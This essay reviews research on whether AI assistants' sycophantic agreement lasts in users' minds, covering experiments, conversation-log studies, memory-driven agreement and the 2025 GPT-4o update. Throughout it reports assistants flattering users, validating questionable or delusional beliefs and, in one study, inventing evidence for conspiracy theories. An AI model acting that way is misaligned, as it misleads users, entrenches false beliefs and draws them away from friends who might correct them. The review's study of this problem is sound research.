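Nobody seems to have tested whether an assistant's endorsement still raises a person's confidence a week later. In their experiments, Batista and Griffiths, Conlon and Schwardmann, and Cheng and colleagues took the last ratings right after the chat or the reply. Accounts of the experiments by Rathje and colleagues include no later ratings.

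Conlon and Schwardmann write that the moderating effect they found is likely to be "stable across time". They base this partly on newer models being no more sycophantic than older ones, so it is a prediction about future chatbots, not about whether a participant would make the same decision a month later.

A confidence rating taken right after a chat could overstate or understate the long-run effect. The user may forget the conversation by the next morning, or she may repeat the chatbot's best argument to a friend, hear no objection and become even more confident.

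### One endorsement or many

Whether one endorsement lasts is a different question from whether many of them add up. Suppose that a chat raises a user's confidence in a mistaken belief by five points. Her confidence a month later depends on how fast that gain fades and on whether further chats about the same belief add anything (all figures are invented):

| How endorsements work | One chat, rating four weeks later | One chat a week, rating right after the fifth |
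|---|---|---|
| Each adds five points, and half of the total gain fades every week | +0.3 | +9.7 |
| The first adds five points that last, and later ones add nothing | +5 | +5 |
| Each adds five points that last | +5 | +25 |

In the first row, a follow-up after a single chat would find almost no effect, yet a user who keeps returning to the subject stays nearly ten points too confident. In the second row, the effect neither fades nor grows. To distinguish these possibilities, a study needs both repeated chats about the same belief and a confidence rating some time after the last chat.

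The simulated users who spiral into delusion treat each endorsement as new evidence, as in the third row, but real people may hear the fifth endorsement as a repetition of the first. The number game doesn't show whether they do, because each round had a new sequence, which at least looked like new evidence.

### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, led by Lujain Ibrahim, who also led the test of warning labels, reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. They include the longest experiment on sycophancy to date, in which 1,364 Americans spent three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or in a control group with no AI.

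Participants with an assistant had 12 conversations of seven to 20 turns each. They chose each topic from the researchers' list of 16, which covered behavior that may be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. A second model removed any validating language from the neutral assistant's replies, so the neutral assistant is a cleaner comparison than a default or critical one.

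The study measured confidence by asking participants after each conversation to rate how certain they felt in their perspective. People with the sycophantic assistant were more certain than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. Over the three weeks, certainty stayed flat or fell slightly.

This is evidence that constant agreement does not gradually make people surer of their own judgment in general. If it did, certainty should have risen from session to session, even on new topics. Three weeks of agreement also did not significantly change how people rated themselves against the average person, compared with the neutral assistant (d = 0.06), although Rathje and colleagues had found inflated self-ratings after short chats. People may have rated themselves more favourably against specific people in their lives, but the evidence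 was weak (d = 0.11, p = .080).

The study provides much less evidence about a single false belief. Someone who discussed a friendship on Monday and her sleep on Wednesday rated her certainty about two different things. The session surveys came only after each conversation, so they don't show how much the conversation changed her mind, and the control group had no sessions to compare with. The topics also had no right answers. If a user had discussed the same doubtful plan 12 times, her certainty might have climbed.

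In an earlier study in the same series, 391 people each had one conversation with an assistant and then rated how much support it had given them. The sycophantic assistant scored higher than the neutral one for providing certainty (d = 0.39), meaning confidence and clarity about what to do next. This doesn't necessarily contradict the later result, because people might rate a cheerful assistant highly for reassurance and still feel about as certain as they would have after a neutral chat.

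#### Advice from friends

The clearer changes over the three weeks were in people's relationships. Participants still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and persisted. Feeling understood by the assistant statistically accounted for more than half of it, while increased certainty did not explain it.

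People with the sycophantic assistant also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, but they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered it as an exploratory measure.

These results matter here because friends often correct false beliefs. In another study in the series, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an assistant and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18).

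An endorsement could therefore influence a user's beliefs for longer than its direct effect on confidence would suggest. A user who feels only slightly surer may not call the sister who would have told her she was wrong. In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic assistant also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, and acting on a belief can make it harder to give up. The researchers did not test whether agreement prolongs mistaken beliefs in either of these ways.

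A further study of 1,099 people tested whether the lower satisfaction arose because agreement had turned people against each other. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than people who had talked to the neutral one. This is consistent with the large effects that Cheng and colleagues found if criticism caused much of the difference in their experiments, though the questions also differed between the studies.

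The researchers conclude that sycophancy can have lasting effects even on the median user. But they ran their final survey at the end of the three weeks, so it shows only that the effects continue while people are using the assistant. They didn't measure whether the effects disappear when people stop.

People may not want to stop using a sycophantic assistant. When 500 people briefly tried all three assistants, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann found that users liked extra sycophancy slightly less, but they compared it with a default assistant that already agreed quite often.

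### How durable are other changes of mind?

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports experiments in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. The resulting drop in belief lasted two months.

The immediate effect in such experiments is much larger than the few points that agreement seems to add. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 out of 100 after a conversation with an AI, compared with a fall of 1.4 points in a control group. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23.1% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. A single message tailored to the participant reduced belief by about 10 points more than the control condition, and a full conversation by about 13, so most of the effect came from what the AI wrote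 rather than from the back-and-forth.

A chatbot can also increase belief in a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part. A chatbot that was allowed to invent evidence then argued either for or against the theory.

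A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised participants' belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% during the conversation.

A corrective conversation more than undid these increases. Participants first read that the chatbot might have used false information. They then talked to a second chatbot that had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the experiment without safeguards, to about six points below where people had started, and by 15.4 points in the one with ordinary GPT-4o, to about three points below. The person who had been at 99% dropped to 10%.

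This shows that people could be talked out of a belief they had held for about five minutes, but not how long the belief would have lasted without the correction, because everyone who heard the case for a theory received a correction before leaving. The correction was also unusually good, since it came immediately and from a source with access to exactly what the person had heard. A user who picks up a false idea and talks to a sceptical colleague three months later doesn't get that kind of correction.

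An endorsement that contains no false statements may be harder to correct. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief by 4.6 points on average, even though in about 15% of cases it never really argued for the theory. A corrective chatbot can tell the user that a document was invented, but if the first chatbot only picked out true, suggestive facts, the second has to supply what was left out and persuade the user that it matters.

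These participants were partly undecided, so a chatbot that argued for the theory endorsed an existing suspicion in some and created one in others. People who started above 50 already leaned toward the theory. Separate results for them would come close to measuring how a well-argued endorsement affects a false belief, because a fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. But Costello and colleagues leave the question of whether committed believers become more entrenched to future work.

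#### Why agreement might fade faster, or slower

The fact that new arguments had an effect for two months doesn't imply that agreement would. Someone who learns why a conspiracy theory can't be right can recall the reason whenever the subject comes up. But if a chatbot just tells a user that she is right, she learns only that it agreed with her. Once she forgets the chat, she has the same reasons for her belief as before, and her confidence may well return to its old level.

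On the other hand, an endorsement is probably challenged less afterwards. The former believer's doubts last even though he goes back to the websites and friends that first convinced him. The user who got an endorsement goes back to surroundings that may already support her view, in which case nothing there would reduce her extra confidence.

Koehler and Beauregard's experiment suggests that people also lose track of where their beliefs came from. A user may remember a reason long after she has forgotten that it came from a chatbot that agrees with almost everyone. If so, its source will no longer make her doubt it.

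The content of an endorsement could therefore matter more after months than in the first few minutes. The effect of one-sided facts could last about as well as that of a correction, while the effect of plain validation could fade. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment separated facts from validation, so repeating it with a follow-up two months later would test this directly.

If half of their four-point rise in certainty remained, such a follow-up would again need about 900 people in each group to detect it reliably, under the same assumptions as before, and all of them would have to return.

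### When the assistant remembers the user

Repeated use can change the assistant as well as the user, because many chatbots store a profile of the user from earlier conversations and take it into account when they reply. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether these profiles make chatbots more agreeable.

Researchers had 38 American college students use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions over two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then put personal-advice questions to five models, with and without a student's chat history, and counted how often the reply avoided pointing out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

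With a stored profile, this kind of agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's agreement didn't change significantly with a profile, but it rose by 25% when the model received the conversations themselves. GPT-5.1's agreement didn't change significantly with either.

Some of the increase did not depend on the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%, after artificial conversations that involved no students. A long conversation alone may make some models agree more.

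If profiles increase agreement with people who are wrong, a user's past experience with an assistant becomes a poor guide to how much its agreement should raise her confidence. In an invented example, a new assistant agrees with a user 90% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong, and she learns to trust it accordingly. When she is 60% sure of something, its agreement should raise her confidence to 77%. After some months of storing her preferences, it agrees with her 95% of the time when she is right and 70% of the time when she is wrong, so its agreement should now raise her confidence only to 67%. She isn't told about the change, so her confidence still rises to 77%.

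Asking open questions keeps a user's own theory out of the conversation, but an assistant with a memory may already have inferred it. The user could then get her own opinion back and take it for an independent answer. Jain and colleagues asked the students to rate explanations of political topics from two of the models, written with and without their history. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the views of 71% of the students at least fairly well, and Claude Sonnet 4 those of 45%. When a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations reflected the student's views more strongly, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

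The study measured what models write, not what users believe, so it gives a reason to expect users' confidence to grow but doesn't show that it does. It had only 38 participants, all students. The result for GPT-5.1 also suggests that developers can avoid the problem. The three-week experiment couldn't have detected this effect because its assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations. People who use a chatbot with such a memory might become more confident over time in a way that those participants did not.

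### Records of real conversations

Unlike experiments, logs from deployed chatbots include beliefs that matter to the user and conversations that run to hundreds of messages. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models read and classified the conversations.

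One of their measures, "reality distortion potential", rates how far a conversation could lead the user to hold distorted beliefs:

| Level | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Is sycophantic, or lets a minor factual error pass |
| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs, fails to challenge misperceptions or gives biased information |
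| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or fabricates information |

Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases among them.

They also looked for signs that users had actually adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it or writing "you've opened my eyes". They found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. In one group of roughly 50 conversations, users had come to believe in surveillance plots, hidden romantic feelings and similar ideas. Some seemed to have ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements as a result. Most still expressed these beliefs and showed no regret.

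In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, the assistant most often did so by validating what the user already thought. It rarely fabricated anything outright. Most of these conversations escalated. A typical user began with a suspicion, asked whether she was crazy, was told she wasn't, and built a larger theory on that answer.

These users sound surer at the end than at the beginning, but the logs aren't enough to establish that the assistant's agreement caused the change. Someone whose suspicions were growing anyway would also write more, ask for more reassurance and get it. Ruling this out would require a comparison with similar users whose assistant stayed neutral or who had nobody to ask. The logs also contain no confidence ratings, only phrases that a model classified as signs of belief.

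The rates are also rough. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. Severe cases are also so rare that if the classifier wrongly labelled one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the reported rate.

Sharma and colleagues probably also missed some adopted beliefs. They treat their figure as a lower bound because many people never tell the chatbot what they did next. Because they looked at each conversation separately, their data don't show whether a user dropped the idea the next day or still believes it.

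Transcripts also don't always show whether the belief was false. The distortions were most often about what other people think or feel. If an assistant confirms that a user's boyfriend is a narcissist, the claim may be true even though the assistant has no basis for being so sure.

Sharma and colleagues tracked trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, values or actions became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs or regretted their actions increased that summer and then declined. The researchers don't know why. New models came out at about that time, but users may also have changed, or become more willing to discuss personal problems.

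Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Ratings were far lower when users had sent a message the chatbot wrote and then regretted it. Evidently, people complain when they notice the harm, and people who hold a false belief don't realize it is false.

#### Collected cases

Reports from users and their families cover longer periods than a single transcript. Chandra and colleagues cite a collection of roughly 300 cases in which people became convinced of implausible ideas while talking to chatbots. Jain and colleagues report that one such conversation lasted 300 hours.

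These cases show that extreme confidence in a false idea can last for weeks while a chatbot constantly agrees with it, but they don't show how often this happens. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to figures that Conlon and Schwardmann cite, so 300 cases would be one for every three million users. The true number is surely higher, since most people don't report these experiences, but nobody knows by how much.

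The larger problem is that the collection includes only people who became convinced. It leaves out those who received the same flattery and lost interest, and those who developed a similar delusion without a chatbot. Some of the people included might have become deluded anyway, and the chatbot may have changed only what the delusion was about or how quickly it developed.

Full chat logs, such as those in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, improve on this a little because researchers can follow one belief from message to message. *The Dynamics of Delusion* found that chatbots had a lasting influence on users, which is about the closest thing to a measurement of persistence in real use. But it measured the content of later messages in conversations that had already gone wrong, not how sure the users were.

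#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o conspicuously flattering and agreeable, then withdrew it within days after users complained. This episode is closer to an experiment than the case collections are, because the model became more agreeable and then less so for all users, for reasons unrelated to any one user's beliefs. If people expressed more certainty in their opinions during those days than just before and just after, growing suspicions or an unusual personality would be a poor explanation for the difference.

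No such comparison seems to exist. The complaints show that users can notice a sudden jump in flattery, but not that it affected them, and they might not notice a gradual increase. Ordinary logs from those days would also be hard to interpret, because many people had heard about the update and were testing it with absurd ideas they didn't believe. A few days is too short to show whether confidence builds up over months.

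Companies often test a new version of an AI assistant on a random share of their users before releasing it to the rest. They could measure the effect of the assistant's agreement, and how long it lasts, by asking those users how sure they are of a few checkable beliefs they discussed with the assistant, then asking again a month after the trial ends.
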